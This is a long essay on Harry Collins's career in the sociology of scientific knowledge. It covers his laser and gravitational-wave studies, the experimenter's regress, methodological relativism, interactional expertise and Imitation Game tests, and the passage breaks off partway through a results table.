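# Harry Collins: the career of a sociologist of scientific knowledge and expertise

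## Training, university posts and honours

Harry Collins (born 13 June 1943) is a British sociologist of science. At the University of Bath in the 1970s he helped found the sociology of scientific knowledge (SSK), which studies how scientists come to agree on what is true and treats their findings and theories as open to sociological explanation. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and he was still following them when they made the first accepted detection in 2015. He has written on artificial intelligence since the 1980s. In 1997 he moved to Cardiff University, where he became founding director of a research centre on expertise. Collins regards these as a single subject. In his view, knowledge belongs to social groups, and people acquire it mainly by spending time among those who already have it.

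### From school physics to Winch and Kuhn

At school Collins expected to become a scientist. He took physics, chemistry, pure mathematics and applied mathematics for his A-levels, the English school-leaving examinations, he recalled in a May 1997 interview published by Boczkowski (1999) as *A la búsqueda de cánones universales de racionalidad*. In the same interview, he said he became a sociologist by accident, because he wanted to go to Liverpool and a sociology degree was on offer in the city. According to *Harry's Code* (Jomisko, 2013), he started the degree in 1964, on a University of London syllabus that included a lot of philosophy.

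According to Fetz and Collins (2018), in *Cracking the Crystal in STS*, British sociology at the time took its agenda from the London School of Economics (LSE) and expected its students to know the philosophy of science. (STS is science and technology studies, the wider field to which SSK belongs.) Collins told Boczkowski that he passed through the usual stages. He was first a logical positivist, holding that a statement means something only if logic or observation can show whether it is true. Then he followed Karl Popper, for whom a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it.

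Peter Winch's *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) ended this. Collins came across it in 1967 and could not understand it at first, so he reread it until he could. He has called it "the foundation for everything I have done ever since". Winch, a British philosopher, argued that nobody can explain what people do in the way a physicist explains how bodies move, because what an action is depends on the rules and ideas of the people who perform it.

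Winch drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, particularly the notion of a form of life, the shared practices and language that give words and rules their meaning. For example, a raised hand can greet a friend, stop a bus or cast a vote. People who share a form of life see at once which is meant, though no measurement of the arm would show it. Someone who makes the same movement in the wrong company may seem to be joking, hostile, mad or just foreign. Collins and Thorne (2026) still use this point in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, almost sixty years after Collins first read Winch.

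In about 1968 he picked up a second book, this time off a shelf in the LSE bookshop because he liked the title. It was *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by the American historian of science Thomas Kuhn, whom he had never heard of. Kuhn argued that scientists normally work inside a paradigm, a set of shared assumptions and model solutions that they rarely question, and that in a scientific revolution one paradigm displaces another. Collins found this easy because Winch had already sent him back to Wittgenstein, and he took Kuhn to be applying the idea of forms of life to science.

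That is a selective reading of Kuhn, who had come to his view through the history of physics, but it was productive. If a paradigm is a form of life, a sociologist can go into a laboratory much as an anthropologist goes into a village, and ask what a newcomer has to learn to belong.

Almost all of this comes from Collins's recollections decades later. He names the same books in the same order across the interviews, but it is less clear whether Winch was part of his degree. He told Boczkowski that he read Winch's book after finishing the degree, through a series of coincidences, yet in 2018 he described it as something every British sociology student read, and both accounts may be true.

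### Essex, and two more ideas

Collins took his master's degree at the University of Essex in 1970–71, when people there were arguing about whether any standards of rationality hold for everyone. The stock example was the poison oracle of the Azande in central Africa, which the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard had described in 1937. The Azande answered questions by giving poison to a chicken and seeing whether it lived or died. The debate was about whether this was irrational by any standard, or only by the standard of outsiders with their own form of life.

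Collins wrote his coursework on questions of this kind, and he saw a way to study them empirically. He thought that if anything supplies a universal standard of reason, it is surely science, so one could observe how scientists settle what is true. Most of his fellow students wrote their dissertations in a library, which he also wanted to avoid, so he drove around British laboratories asking physicists how they had learned to build a new type of laser.

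Earlier American research on how doctors heard about new developments had tracked the passage of information from one person to another. Collins instead expected the skill to spread through socialisation, which means learning a group's language and practices by spending time among its members. Young children learn to talk this way, picking up the language and local accent of the people around them without studying grammar.

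Collins learned of the third idea, tacit knowledge, only after he had submitted the laser study to the journal *Science Studies*. One of the referees, the sociologist Michael Mulkay, remarked that Collins was writing about tacit knowledge, a term Collins had never heard. It comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, and it covers knowledge that people use but have not put into words, or cannot. Most cyclists, for instance, do not know how they stay upright. Collins put the term into the title of the paper, which came out in 1974 and established him as an expert on the subject.

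Collins told Fetz that this had been "both good and bad". Polanyi cared about personal understanding and instinct, whereas Collins had been thinking about what a whole group shares. Riding a bicycle can involve both. Balance is a bodily knack that a person could learn alone on an empty road. Riding through a city also takes a sense of what drivers and other cyclists will tolerate, which varies between countries and can be learned only from the society that uses those roads. Collins's arguments about expertise and machines rely mostly on this second, social kind of tacit knowledge.

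### What SSK asked that Merton did not

Collins went from Essex to Bath for a doctorate under Stephen Cotgrove. The plan was to compare the laser with sciences where there was more controversy. He later said that when he began this research he did not know that a sociology of science existed.

The leading figure in the earlier sociology of science was the American sociologist Robert Merton. He and his followers studied science as an institution, asking what norms scientists hold one another to and how a scientific community hands out credit and rewards. They did not try to explain why scientists accept one finding and reject another, which they considered a matter for evidence and logic. The sociology of scientific knowledge (SSK) took up that question. Collins writes on Cardiff University's page *The Science Wars* that the new field added the analysis of the content of science to the analysis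 of its social organisation.

The sociology of scientific knowledge (SSK) also introduced the principle of symmetry, which many scientists disliked. Under this principle, a sociologist analyses true and false science in the same way. If physicists accept one claimed discovery and reject another, the sociologist cannot explain this by saying that the first was true and the second was a mistake. Nobody knew the answer at the time, so the sociologist has to show how people on both sides argued their way to one. Some scientists took this to mean that social factors pollute science. Collins replies that all human activity is social, so "pollute" makes no sense here, and that for SSK scientific truth remains the model of truth about the natural world.

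Collins met with some praise as well as hostility from the followers of Merton. He remembers one of them, he thinks Bernard Barber, telling him in 1976 that his studies had shown sociologists for the first time how to get inside science, and that he need only give up the relativism. Relativism here means, roughly, refusing to let the truth of a finding explain why people believe it. Collins refused to give it up because he found it the exciting part. His position later softened. On the Cardiff page he writes that, leaving aside relativism as a rule of method, he could rewrite his work from any philosophical standpoint and change only a few words at the beginning and end. This goes some way towards Barber's position, though the rule of method is an important exception.

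Collins told Boczkowski that his own group and one in Edinburgh came to SSK separately, and that Edinburgh was a year or two ahead on the theory and the history. He gives priority to a 1973 article by the Edinburgh philosopher David Bloor on Wittgenstein and the sociology of mathematics. He claims to have done the first empirical studies of science as it was happening. He is not surprised by the coincidence, because he, Bloor and Bloor's colleague Barry Barnes all came out of the same philosophical British sociology and had all been thinking about Wittgenstein.

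### Bath, Southampton and Cardiff

Collins stayed at Bath to teach, and the group around him there became known as the Bath School. The date of his doctorate is uncertain. Escavador's *Harold Maurice Collins*, a copy of a Brazilian academic CV, gives 1981, long after his first papers had made his name. That date is plausible, but the page is weak evidence for it, because it also puts his first degree at Cardiff instead of Liverpool and says he directed a Cardiff research centre from 1981, sixteen years before he moved there.

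According to Boczkowski's introduction to the 1997 interview, Collins taught at Bath and then at the University of Southampton, and became professor of sociology at Cardiff in 1997. He recalls telephoning an American science official from his office in Bath and being asked about *The Golem*, which was published in 1993, so he was still at Bath in that year or later. The Southampton post must therefore have been short. The 1997 date for Cardiff is firmer, since Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) also gives it.

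The same article names Collins as founding director of Cardiff's Centre for the Study of Knowledge, Expertise and Science (KES), which studies the nature of expertise in science and society. The centre brings sociologists, historians and philosophers of science together with researchers on journalism and the media. According to Cardiff University's *Centre for the Study of Knowledge Expertise Science*, its main task is to develop the programme that Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans set out in a 2002 paper. Its members have worked on disputes where the public has a stake in who counts as an expert, such as those over genetically modified crops and the MMR vaccine. Collins was still director in 2012, by then as Distinguished Research Professor. Evans is now the centre's contact.

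Collins also held several short visiting posts, which his Cardiff University staff profile, *Professor Harry Collins*, lists by year. He visited Princeton in 1983, Xerox's research laboratory PARC in 1987, the University of California at San Diego in 1993 and Cornell in 2001. An affiliation at Cambridge in 1999 and visits to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin in 2002 and the California Institute of Technology in 2003 put him among historians and philosophers more than sociologists.

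In February 2026 the journal *Synthese* accepted a paper by Collins and Simon Thorne, a computer scientist at Cardiff Metropolitan University. The paper lists Collins at the Institute of Education of University College London (UCL), his most recent affiliation. Cardiff University's *Browse by Current Cardiff authors* also still includes him, with papers from as late as 2025.

### Honours and the European grant

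Collins's first major honour was the presidency of the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), the field's international scholarly association. His Cardiff profile gives the term as 1991–93, while the Society's *Past Presidents* gives it as 1992–93 and lists his predecessor, Harriet Zuckerman, for 1991. Perhaps the handover came late in 1991. The list also shows how far the field had moved since Merton was the Society's first president, in 1975–76, and Barber held the office in 1980–81.

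In 1995 the American Sociological Association gave its Robert K. Merton Book Prize to *The Golem*, which Collins wrote with Trevor Pinch, his colleague from the Bath years. Both were among those who had broken most openly with Merton's approach. In the book they retell episodes from the history of science, including failures and unresolved doubts, for readers with no scientific training, while insisting that science is still the best method for finding out about the world.

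Collins received the J. D. Bernal Prize in October 1997, at the 4S meeting in Tucson. The Society awards it each year to one person for distinguished career contributions to the field. Collins was 54 and had hardly begun the work on expertise that now makes up much of his publication list.

In 2012 he became a Fellow of the British Academy, the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences. Cardiff University's *Honour for studying the scientists* (2012) gives the reason as his role in establishing the sociological study of science, and Collins himself commented that his early work had helped to get the subject started. The Learned Society of Wales, the Welsh national academy, elected him a Fellow in 2013. The career award and the British Academy fellowship are good evidence of what his peers think of the founding work of the 1970s and 1980s, but much weaker evidence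 for his later claims about expertise. They have little bearing on what he says about machines, although a specialist group of the British Computer Society gave him a prize for a conference paper in 1985.

From 2011 to 2016 Collins held an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council, an award for established researchers with ambitious projects. The grant was worth €2,260,083, according to Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game*, and it funded a new way of comparing societies by testing how well members of one group can pass as members of another.

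## Interview studies of laboratories and the Bath School

### Learning to build a laser

For his master's degree, Collins studied the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser, which runs on carbon dioxide and produces a powerful infrared beam. In the late 1960s many laboratories wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but current tends to jump through dense gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory got round this by firing very short pulses across the gas instead of along it, so that each pulse ended before an arc could form. The laboratory had a working laser early in 1968, but the work stayed secret for two years.

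In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported that by the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He found them by asking at each laboratory for the names of others. As a check, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found no more. He interviewed at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped to pass the technique to Britain.

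Collins told Jomisko that he could easily tell who had learned to build a working TEA laser, because the laser could make a lump of concrete smoke.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Apart from the inventors, those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Collins also twice heard of people who failed to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

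Scientists sometimes withheld information deliberately. One at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and others answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. But often the builders themselves did not know what made their lasers work. For one type of electrode, the laboratory that had developed it supplied a set of equations and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. One group found the electrodes impossible to machine. Another got working electrodes by filing them roughly to shape from templates, and an American group did so by using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

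Collins's clearest example, which he gave to Physics Today in 2021, is the length of one wire in the laser. On a circuit diagram, a line joins the capacitor, which stores the charge, to the laser's top electrode, but the line's length doesn't show how long the wire should be. Capacitors of this kind are big and heavy, so people who worked from the diagram stood theirs on the bench and ran a long lead up to the electrode. A long lead has a high inductance, so it resists sudden changes in current, and the laser needs a sudden pulse. Their lasers looked right but did not work. People who had visited a working laboratory copied the complicated metal frame they had seen there, which held the capacitor close to the electrode. This kept their lead short enough, whether or not they knew that its length mattered.

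In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) calls this kind of knowledge "unrecognized knowledge". One scientist does something without realising that it is important, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing. As the science improves, people may recognise such knowledge and write it down. Once someone understands the role of inductance, they can write "keep the lead short" on a diagram. The laser study is therefore good evidence that builders relied on knowledge nobody had yet stated, but it does not show that such knowledge can never be stated.

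Collins told Fetz in 2018 that he had been lucky to get "a very clean result", in which the scientists with a working laser were exactly those who had spent time with people who had one. The results in the 1974 paper are messier. Attempts that followed a visit often failed, and the builders had to go back or telephone again. A British group outside the sample built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. So in these laboratories contact seems to have been necessary but not sufficient. Collins also admitted that he had picked an unusually favourable case, because the field was so new that few of the scientists could have learned its tricks as students.

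A later case supports the same conclusion. For about twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, ring for far longer than anyone in the West could measure. After a series of failures, a group at the University of Glasgow exchanged visits with them in 1998. The group got a comparable result in June 1999, with a Moscow physicist in the laboratory. It had begun to trust the Russian measurements within days of arriving in Moscow, long before seeing one succeed.

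### Weber's detectors

In 1972 Collins bought an old Ford for $200 and drove 7,000 miles around North America for the comparison he had planned for his doctorate. Articles in *New Scientist* had led him to two controversial fields, gravitational wave detection and parapsychology. In parapsychology he looked at psychokinesis, the supposed power to affect objects by thought alone.

His supervisor suggested adding a theoretical field, so he took on the theory of amorphous semiconductors, which are semiconductors without a regular crystal structure. He dropped it after about a dozen interviews because he could not follow the physics. He later told Fetz that the failure was useful because someone who knows what it feels like not to understand can be more confident about what they do understand.

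Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time, predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity. In the 1960s Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, built the first instruments meant to detect them, heavy aluminium bars that a passing wave should set ringing very slightly. Weber said he was detecting waves. Other physicists doubted it, partly because waves strong enough to show up in his bars would have carried far more energy than they thought any likely source could supply.

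Driving across Nevada at the end of the trip, Collins realised that he had no test equivalent to the smoking concrete. If Weber was right, a working detector should register waves, but if his critics were right, it should register nothing, because real waves would be much too weak for a detector of this type. Collins therefore could not tell who had learned to build a working one, and he thought he had wasted his grant. About twenty minutes later, he saw that the physicists had the same problem, and that the way they dealt with it was more interesting than what he had set out to study.

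### The experimenter's regress

In *The Seven Sexes*, Collins (1975) turned that thought into an argument about replication, repeating an experiment to check its result. Suppose a physicist builds a bar, runs it for months and records nothing. This counts against Weber only if the bar was good enough and the physicist ran it well. Experimenting is a skill, and much of it is tacit, so nobody can use a list of instructions to confirm that an experiment was done properly. Usually the result shows whether it was, as with the laser. But the right result for a gravitational wave detector depends on whether strong waves are reaching the Earth. To find that out, physicists need a good detector, and they cannot tell which detectors are good until they know whether the waves are there.

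Weber could therefore say that a critic's bar was not sensitive enough, and the critic could say that Weber was seeing noise. Collins named this circularity the experimenter's regress in his book *Changing Order* (1985). It arises only where people disagree about what a successful experiment would find, and they usually agree. Failed repetitions of the sapphire measurement caused no such dispute, because the Glasgow group attributed them to its own lack of skill.

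In 1975 Collins concluded that the physicists were negotiating what would count as repeating Weber's experiment, rather than really repeating it. He compared established knowledge to a ship in a bottle. Once the glue is dry and the strings are cut, it is hard to believe that the ship was ever a bundle of sticks. Collins wanted to watch people putting the ship in the bottle. He was glad to be writing before anyone knew the outcome, because his account would "look quaint" after scientists had made up their minds, he wrote in a passage that appears in the course slides *Tacit knowledge and experimental reproduction*.

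Physicists made up their minds about Weber's claims in about 1975, when Collins was doing a second round of interviews. In *Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins 1981), he asks how the dispute could end if the regress was real. It never ended for Weber and his supporters. Other physicists had negative results, but each result alone could mean either that there were no waves or that the experimenter lacked skill. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, was the first to say in print without hedging that Weber was wrong, and this seems to have encouraged others to do the same. In 2021 Collins said that to debunk Weber, scientists had to get others to agree that Weber had made mistakes in his statistics and his handling of the data. The two accounts are compatible, but the second gives the mistakes a larger role.

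Collins also applied the approach to people who said they could bend metal with their minds, as the performer Uri Geller claimed to. He and Brian Pamplin, a physicist at Bath, watched children who supposedly had the same ability through a one-way mirror and caught several bending the metal by hand. *Nature* published their letter about the tests in 1975. Yet in *Frames of Meaning* (1982), Collins and Trevor Pinch still treated the dispute over the paranormal symmetrically. Many scientists would find symmetry hardest to accept in a case like this, where an observer had seen the cheating.

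### The Bath School

Collins remembers the group that formed around this work as just himself, Pinch and a graduate student, David Travis. Pinch studied the attempt to count neutrinos, particles that stream out of the Sun, after an experiment found far fewer than theory predicted. Travis studied claims that flatworms could learn, and the trouble biologists had repeating the experiments. All three interviewed scientists while the arguments were still going on.

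In 1981 Collins set out what he called the empirical programme of relativism, which has three stages:

1. Show that the data in a dispute have interpretative flexibility, which means that competent scientists can read them in more than one way.
2. Find out what brings the argument to an end even though it could in principle continue.
3. Connect the way it ended to the wider society outside the laboratory.

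The Weber study covers the first two stages. Collins did much less on the third, which was closer to work in Edinburgh. There, Bloor's Strong Programme combined symmetry with a search for the causes of beliefs. Collins agreed about symmetry, but told Fetz that he "never really understood" what causal explanation was supposed to mean. Donald MacKenzie and Steven Shapin, also at Edinburgh, showed how politics could influence even laboratory work. Collins thought this was good work, but responded that scientists should reduce such influence wherever they find it.

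Collins admits that some of the distance between the groups was "product differentiation". People kept assuming that the Bath researchers belonged to Edinburgh, so the Bath group stressed that its work was empirical. The difference shrank when MacKenzie and Andrew Pickering, also at Edinburgh, took up empirical studies of the kind Bath had pioneered. In 2016 slides from the Cardiff School of Social Sciences, Collins still says that Bath stood apart because it studied present-day science and started from fieldwork instead of theory. He also calls the school influential but "always pretty small".

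Collins disagreed more deeply with Bruno Latour. Latour, a French anthropologist, spent a long period inside a single laboratory, the Salk Institute in California, and wrote *Laboratory Life* (1979) about it with the British sociologist Steve Woolgar. Latour thought that not understanding the science was an advantage, because a stranger notices what insiders take for granted. Collins thinks nobody learns much that way. He also held that researchers should study a scientific topic, such as gravitational waves, and that a researcher who stays in one laboratory will miss the argument between laboratories.

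This seems right for a dispute like Weber's, since no single laboratory settled it. But Latour could watch people work at the bench, whereas Collins in the 1970s mostly heard about the work afterwards.

### From relativism to a rule of method

Collins changed what he meant by "relativism" in the programme's name in about 1981, although *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), an interview in Physics Today, puts the change in 1980. Until then, he told Fetz, he thought his studies were proving that the world really was relative and that scientific knowledge was a social construction. He then realised that they could not prove this. Someone who looks closely at a dispute does not see nature showing one side to be wrong, but nature may still be shaping the outcome in ways that are hard to see.

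So he kept relativism only as a rule about how to do sociology, which he calls methodological relativism. Collins (1998) explains the rule in *What's wrong with relativism?* with an example from physics. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's movement through the ether, the substance thought to carry light, and detected no movement. Dayton Miller later reported a speed of 11 kilometres per second and won a prize for it from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Physicists now regard Miller's result as a mistake. Under Collins's rule, a sociologist who asks why most scientists believed Michelson and Morley may not answer "because they were right". The scientists were trying to find out whether Michelson and Morley were right, so using that to explain their decision would be circular.

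Elsewhere Collins compares this to explaining why some Christians believe that the bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ while others do not. A sociologist explains the difference by studying the histories of the two groups without examining the bread.

In practice the rule changes which questions a researcher asks. In 1989 a group of physicists reported that bar detectors had picked up something at the time of a 1987 supernova. On standard physics, this would have meant 2,400 times the mass of the Sun turning entirely into gravitational waves. The physicists called this incredible, but thought they should publish in case something odd was going on. Collins looked at what other scientists had been able to read, rather than simply concluding that the physicists were wrong. *Physical Review* had rejected the paper before another journal accepted it. *Physical Review* then published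 a criticism of the paper and refused the physicists' reply.

Jean Bricmont, a Belgian physicist, objected that a sociologist has to know enough science to understand the scientific reasons for preferring Michelson and Morley. Collins answered that this demand was absurd, because it would mean knowing more than Miller, an expert who got it wrong. I do not think this fully answers the objection.

Scientists in the 1930s could have had good reasons to distrust Miller's measurements without knowing how the dispute would end, and a sociologist who follows the rule can still report those reasons.

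Pinch has written that by 1981 Collins held much the same methodological relativism as the Strong Programme. Pinch (2013) also argues that Collins's two best-known ideas are in tension, because the work on tacit knowledge has an underlying realism while the experimenter's regress is constructivist. The laser study does depend on some lasers really working and others not. Collins could reply that nobody disputed which lasers worked, so a sociologist had no reason to question it either.

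### Can interviews explain why a dispute ended?

In 1983 Michael Mulkay, who had refereed the laser paper, joined Jonathan Potter and Steven Yearley in attacking Collins's methods. As Collins recalls, they said his data were unreliable because he had done many interviews and then used the quotations that suited him. They wanted sociologists to study how scientists talk, since a scientist may describe the same event differently on different occasions. Mulkay and Nigel Gilbert concluded that any historian's account will also remain one of many plausible ones. Shapin replied in *Talking History*.

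Collins thought this "utterly stupid". He argued that anyone who sorts talk into types also has to interpret it, so the same doubt applies to the sorting. He added that the quotations in his books illustrate what he has understood and are not the data. The first reply is good, but the second makes the problem worse for readers, who have to trust that he understood correctly and cannot check the interviews he left out.

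Allan Franklin, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science, challenged the conclusion itself in a 1994 article, *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*. He argued that physicists could test a detector without knowing whether gravitational waves were there, mainly by calibrating it. Weber's critics sent small electrical pulses of known energy into their bars and checked that the pulses showed up. Their method of analysis found these pulses much better than Weber's did. Weber answered that his method might be better for real waves, which could have a different shape. Some critics then tried his method on their own data and still found no gravitational waves.

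Weber had also made errors. A mistake in a computer program had produced most of the signals on one of his tapes. He had reported that his detector and another group's registered signals at the same moment, but because of a mix-up over time zones, the recordings were actually more than four hours apart. Franklin concluded that physicists had rejected Weber's claims for good reasons.

Collins replied in the same journal that the case confirmed the regress, because calibration works only if an electrical pulse is similar enough to a gravitational wave, and someone has to judge that it is. In his interviews, physicists had also weighed the same evidence differently and judged one another's experiments partly by reputation, personality and laboratory size.

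Franklin argues more convincingly about whether the critics were reasonable. The tests and the errors gave them strong grounds, and an account that left these out would explain the episode poorly. Collins is right that none of it forced Weber to give in, and Weber never did. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* offers a way to hold both views, since a decision can be social, in that a community with its own norms reaches it, and still be thoroughly rational. Franklin and Collins published a joint chapter in 2016, *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement*.

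Franklin relied mainly on the published record, where physicists set out their reasons in order. Collins had talked to them in 1972 and again in 1975, so he heard doubts that never reached print, and he heard them before everyone knew who had won. But interviews are weaker evidence of what changed someone's mind. In *The TEA Set*, Collins quoted a physicist who said that people forget within six months who gave them an idea. He used this against researchers who relied on questionnaires, but it applies to interviews too. Interviews also could not establish that the dispute would have dragged on without Garwin.

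### *The Golem* and the science wars

These arguments reached a much larger audience through *The Golem* (1993), which included the Weber story and the ether experiments. In the 1990s some scientists accused sociologists and literary scholars of undermining science, in a quarrel known as the science wars. In its best-known episode, in 1996, the physicist Alan Sokal got a cultural studies journal to publish a paper he had deliberately filled with nonsense.

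David Mermin, a physicist at Cornell, complained that *The Golem* made belief in relativity seem to rest on a few doubtful experiments, when physicists had many connected reasons for accepting it. The exchange continued in Collins, Pinch and Mermin (1997), *Sociologists, Scientist Pick at Threads of Argument about Science*. Bricmont singled out Collins and Pinch's statement that scientists at the research front cannot settle their disagreements through better experiments, more knowledge or clearer thinking. This is false as a general statement, since scientists regularly settle disagreements that way. For the 1998 edition, Collins and Pinch changed "disagreements" to "deep disagreements" and discussed the sentence at length.

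Collins told Fetz that his side had easily won all the arguments, but the new wording suggests that the critics won at least one. His claim that the book was never an attack on science is stronger, because the book praises scientists as skilled craftspeople and the foremost experts on the natural world. In 2001 he and the chemist Jay Labinger edited *The One Culture?*, in which scientists and sociologists, including Mermin and Bricmont, answered one another at length.

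The physicists Collins had studied were friendlier. He had avoided sending them his early papers and had even tried to hide the papers from them. When Rich Isaacson, who directed gravitational physics at the US National Science Foundation, asked him on the telephone about *The Golem*, Collins assumed the conversation was over. Isaacson said he would love to talk to him. Collins then found out that gravitational-wave physicists had read the early papers and liked them, though he suspects they may not have taken in what he was saying about science.

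## Fieldwork among gravitational-wave physicists and tests of expertise

### Back among the physicists

Collins returned to gravitational waves in the early 1990s, after several years of work on artificial intelligence. Rich Isaacson's welcome mattered because the National Science Foundation was paying for a new kind of detector, the interferometer. An interferometer splits a laser beam, sends the halves down two long arms at right angles, and compares them when they return. A gravitational wave should very slightly stretch one arm and squeeze the other. The American project, LIGO (Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory), has one interferometer in Washington State and another about 2,000 miles away in Louisiana, each with arms 4 kilometres long. Physicists look for signals that reach both, since a passing lorry would shake only one.

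Collins's famous papers on Weber rested on only eight interviews in 1972 and fourteen in 1975–76, according to his *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016). Starting in the mid-1990s, he went to nearly all the physicists' conferences and workshops for about ten years, and spent more time with them than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists. He talked physics with them over coffee and meals, and later also followed their arguments by email. Physicists in Wisconsin were calling him "our sociologist" when the journalist Maggie Koerth-Baker first heard of him, she writes in *The scientist who studies scientists*.

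Collins could now watch the arguments as they happened, but readers still could not check much of what he reported. He told Koerth-Baker that most of his evidence was fleeting talk, so he had no archive to send people to. He liked the people he studied and wanted their project to succeed, and a National Science Foundation grant for LIGO research also supported his fieldwork. He admits that he went "a bit native", but thinks a sociologist can hold opinions about the science and set them aside when analysing it.

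### Four books and two fake signals

*Gravity's Shadow* (2004) covers the field from Weber's first claims to the building of LIGO, and *Annotated bibliography* (2023), a guide to the philosophy of astrophysics, lists it as the authoritative social history of the field. The book also follows Weber after he lost the dispute over his claims. In 1996 he and a colleague published a paper linking his old signals to gamma-ray bursts. Collins asked physicists what they thought of it and found that he was the only one who had read it.

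His next two books are about blind injections, in which a few members of the collaboration secretly add a fake signal. Their colleagues know that this may happen but not when, and have to decide whether they have found a gravitational wave. In *Gravity's Ghost* (2010) the fake signal is the "Equinox Event", a small jump that appeared at both LIGO sites in the autumn of 2007. In an essay also titled "Gravity's Ghost" (Collins, 2011), he writes that he watched physicists argue about it for 18 months. He reissued the book in 2013 with an account of a second fake, the "Big Dog".

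A blind injection avoids the experimenter's regress because somebody knows the answer and eventually reveals it. In effect, it calibrates the analysts along with the instrument. But Collins's reply to Franklin about calibration still applies, since an injection can only test for the kind of signal that somebody thought to simulate.

Collins told Koerth-Baker that the physicists learned from the Equinox Event how to analyse data better and how hard it would be to convince themselves that they had detected a real wave. They lost interest once they knew the signal was fake, but Collins stayed interested because they had argued just as they would have over a real one.

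His best example of how they argued is the "Airplane Event". The physicists fix every step of an analysis before they look at the data, or "open the box", so that they cannot adjust the method to get the result they want. Once, they opened the box and then found out that a passing aeroplane had caused one of the signals. Under the rule the signal had to stay in the data, but it was common sense to remove it. After violent arguments they removed it, and one physicist left the field in protest. Collins concludes that calculation alone cannot make science, because no set of rules can cover its own application. That seems right, but nobody in this case doubted that an aeroplane had caused the signal.

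*Gravity's Kiss* (2017) is a day-by-day account of the real detection, from the signal of September 2015 to the announcement on 11 February 2016. By then Collins was going to only about one meeting a year and followed events largely by email. Of the 45 people whose messages he saved in the first two days, he roughly knew 20. A few years earlier he would have known about 40. This mattered because he often could not tell how seriously to take a message without knowing the sender. When he told one physicist that an argument seemed very weird, the physicist agreed but said it was less weird considering who had made it.

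Collins has no doubt that gravitational waves are real. He still describes their discovery as social, because scientists had to agree on when to stop asking questions and what level of statistical significance was enough. An essay on the history-of-science blog Shells and Pebbles explains that a stronger version of this view implies other beliefs could have won if the social process had gone differently. The detection makes that harder to believe of gravitational waves, because the signal was far too weak for Weber's bars to have picked up, as his critics had expected. The detection does not affect Collins's methodological relativism.

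Collins was much less happy about the secrecy. While the physicists checked the result, they put journalists off by suggesting it might be another blind injection, although they were fairly sure it was not. He told Reisz (2017), in *Harry Collins is voting to back scientific values*, that the physicists could have said they might be on to something and needed five months to be sure.

### Talking physics without doing it

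In the late 1990s Collins noticed that he was taking part in the kind of technical conversations physicists had with one another, though he could not do the calculations, contribute to papers or help build a detector. He called this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a specialist group's language, gained through long conversation with its members, without the ability to do their practical work. The physicists had both interactional expertise and contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work and add to it.

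In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, LIGO's director, about whether the project was ready to build its large machines. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans 2015) includes part of the transcript. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to almost the level LIGO needed, and that arms a hundred times longer would make up the difference. Collins interrupts the transcript here to ask readers what they would say next. Those who cannot think of anything, he says, have less interactional expertise than he does, however well they followed his book.

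Collins had asked Barish whether the prototype used power recycling, a way of reusing laser light. It did not, though the full-sized machines would need to. Collins then asked whether power recycling might add noise of its own. "Of course," said Barish, but that would be technical noise, which is hard to remove but doesn't threaten the design. The argument came from Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, but Collins had to understand it well enough to find the next question. He did not think this gave him a say in the decision. Barish would have to answer for it, and Collins's opinion had no consequences.

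Collins and Evans generalize from this, arguing that a group can have a language of tennis only if some of its members play, but that one person could learn to understand tennis as players do just by talking to them for long enough. Peer reviewers and managers of technical projects rely on a similar understanding when they judge work they could not do themselves. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) applies the idea to astrophysicists who joined the gravitational-wave field and acted as emissaries from their old one.

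The boldest form of the claim, the strong interactional hypothesis, is that someone with only interactional expertise can, in principle, become so fluent that no test using language alone would distinguish them from a practitioner. Collins and Evans offered it as a conjecture for others to try to refute. They now think it needs changing, because some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops.

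### Imitation Games

The Imitation Game tests such claims. A judge from one group questions a fellow member and a pretender, and tries to tell them apart. In the version *Nature* reported in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions by email, and Collins and another physicist answered them. Nine more physicists then read the answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

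The result is striking, but the test was very small. All nine judges read the same seven pairs of answers, so they were judging a single performance by Collins against a single opponent, who may have answered worse than usual. If the two judges who made a choice were guessing, there was a one-in-four chance that both would pick Collins. The organisers had also excluded mathematical and personal questions and edited out stylistic clues. The test therefore shows that Collins could answer verbal questions about the field well enough to leave specialists unsure, but not that his judgement was as good as theirs on a question that needed a calculation.

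Collins took another test in 2015, partly to see how much he had forgotten, and added other people for comparison. Everyone answered eight new questions. Markers gave each answer one to four points without knowing who had written it, so the maximum score was 32. Those labelled "other physicists" were astronomers and astrophysicists from the specialists' department.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
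|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
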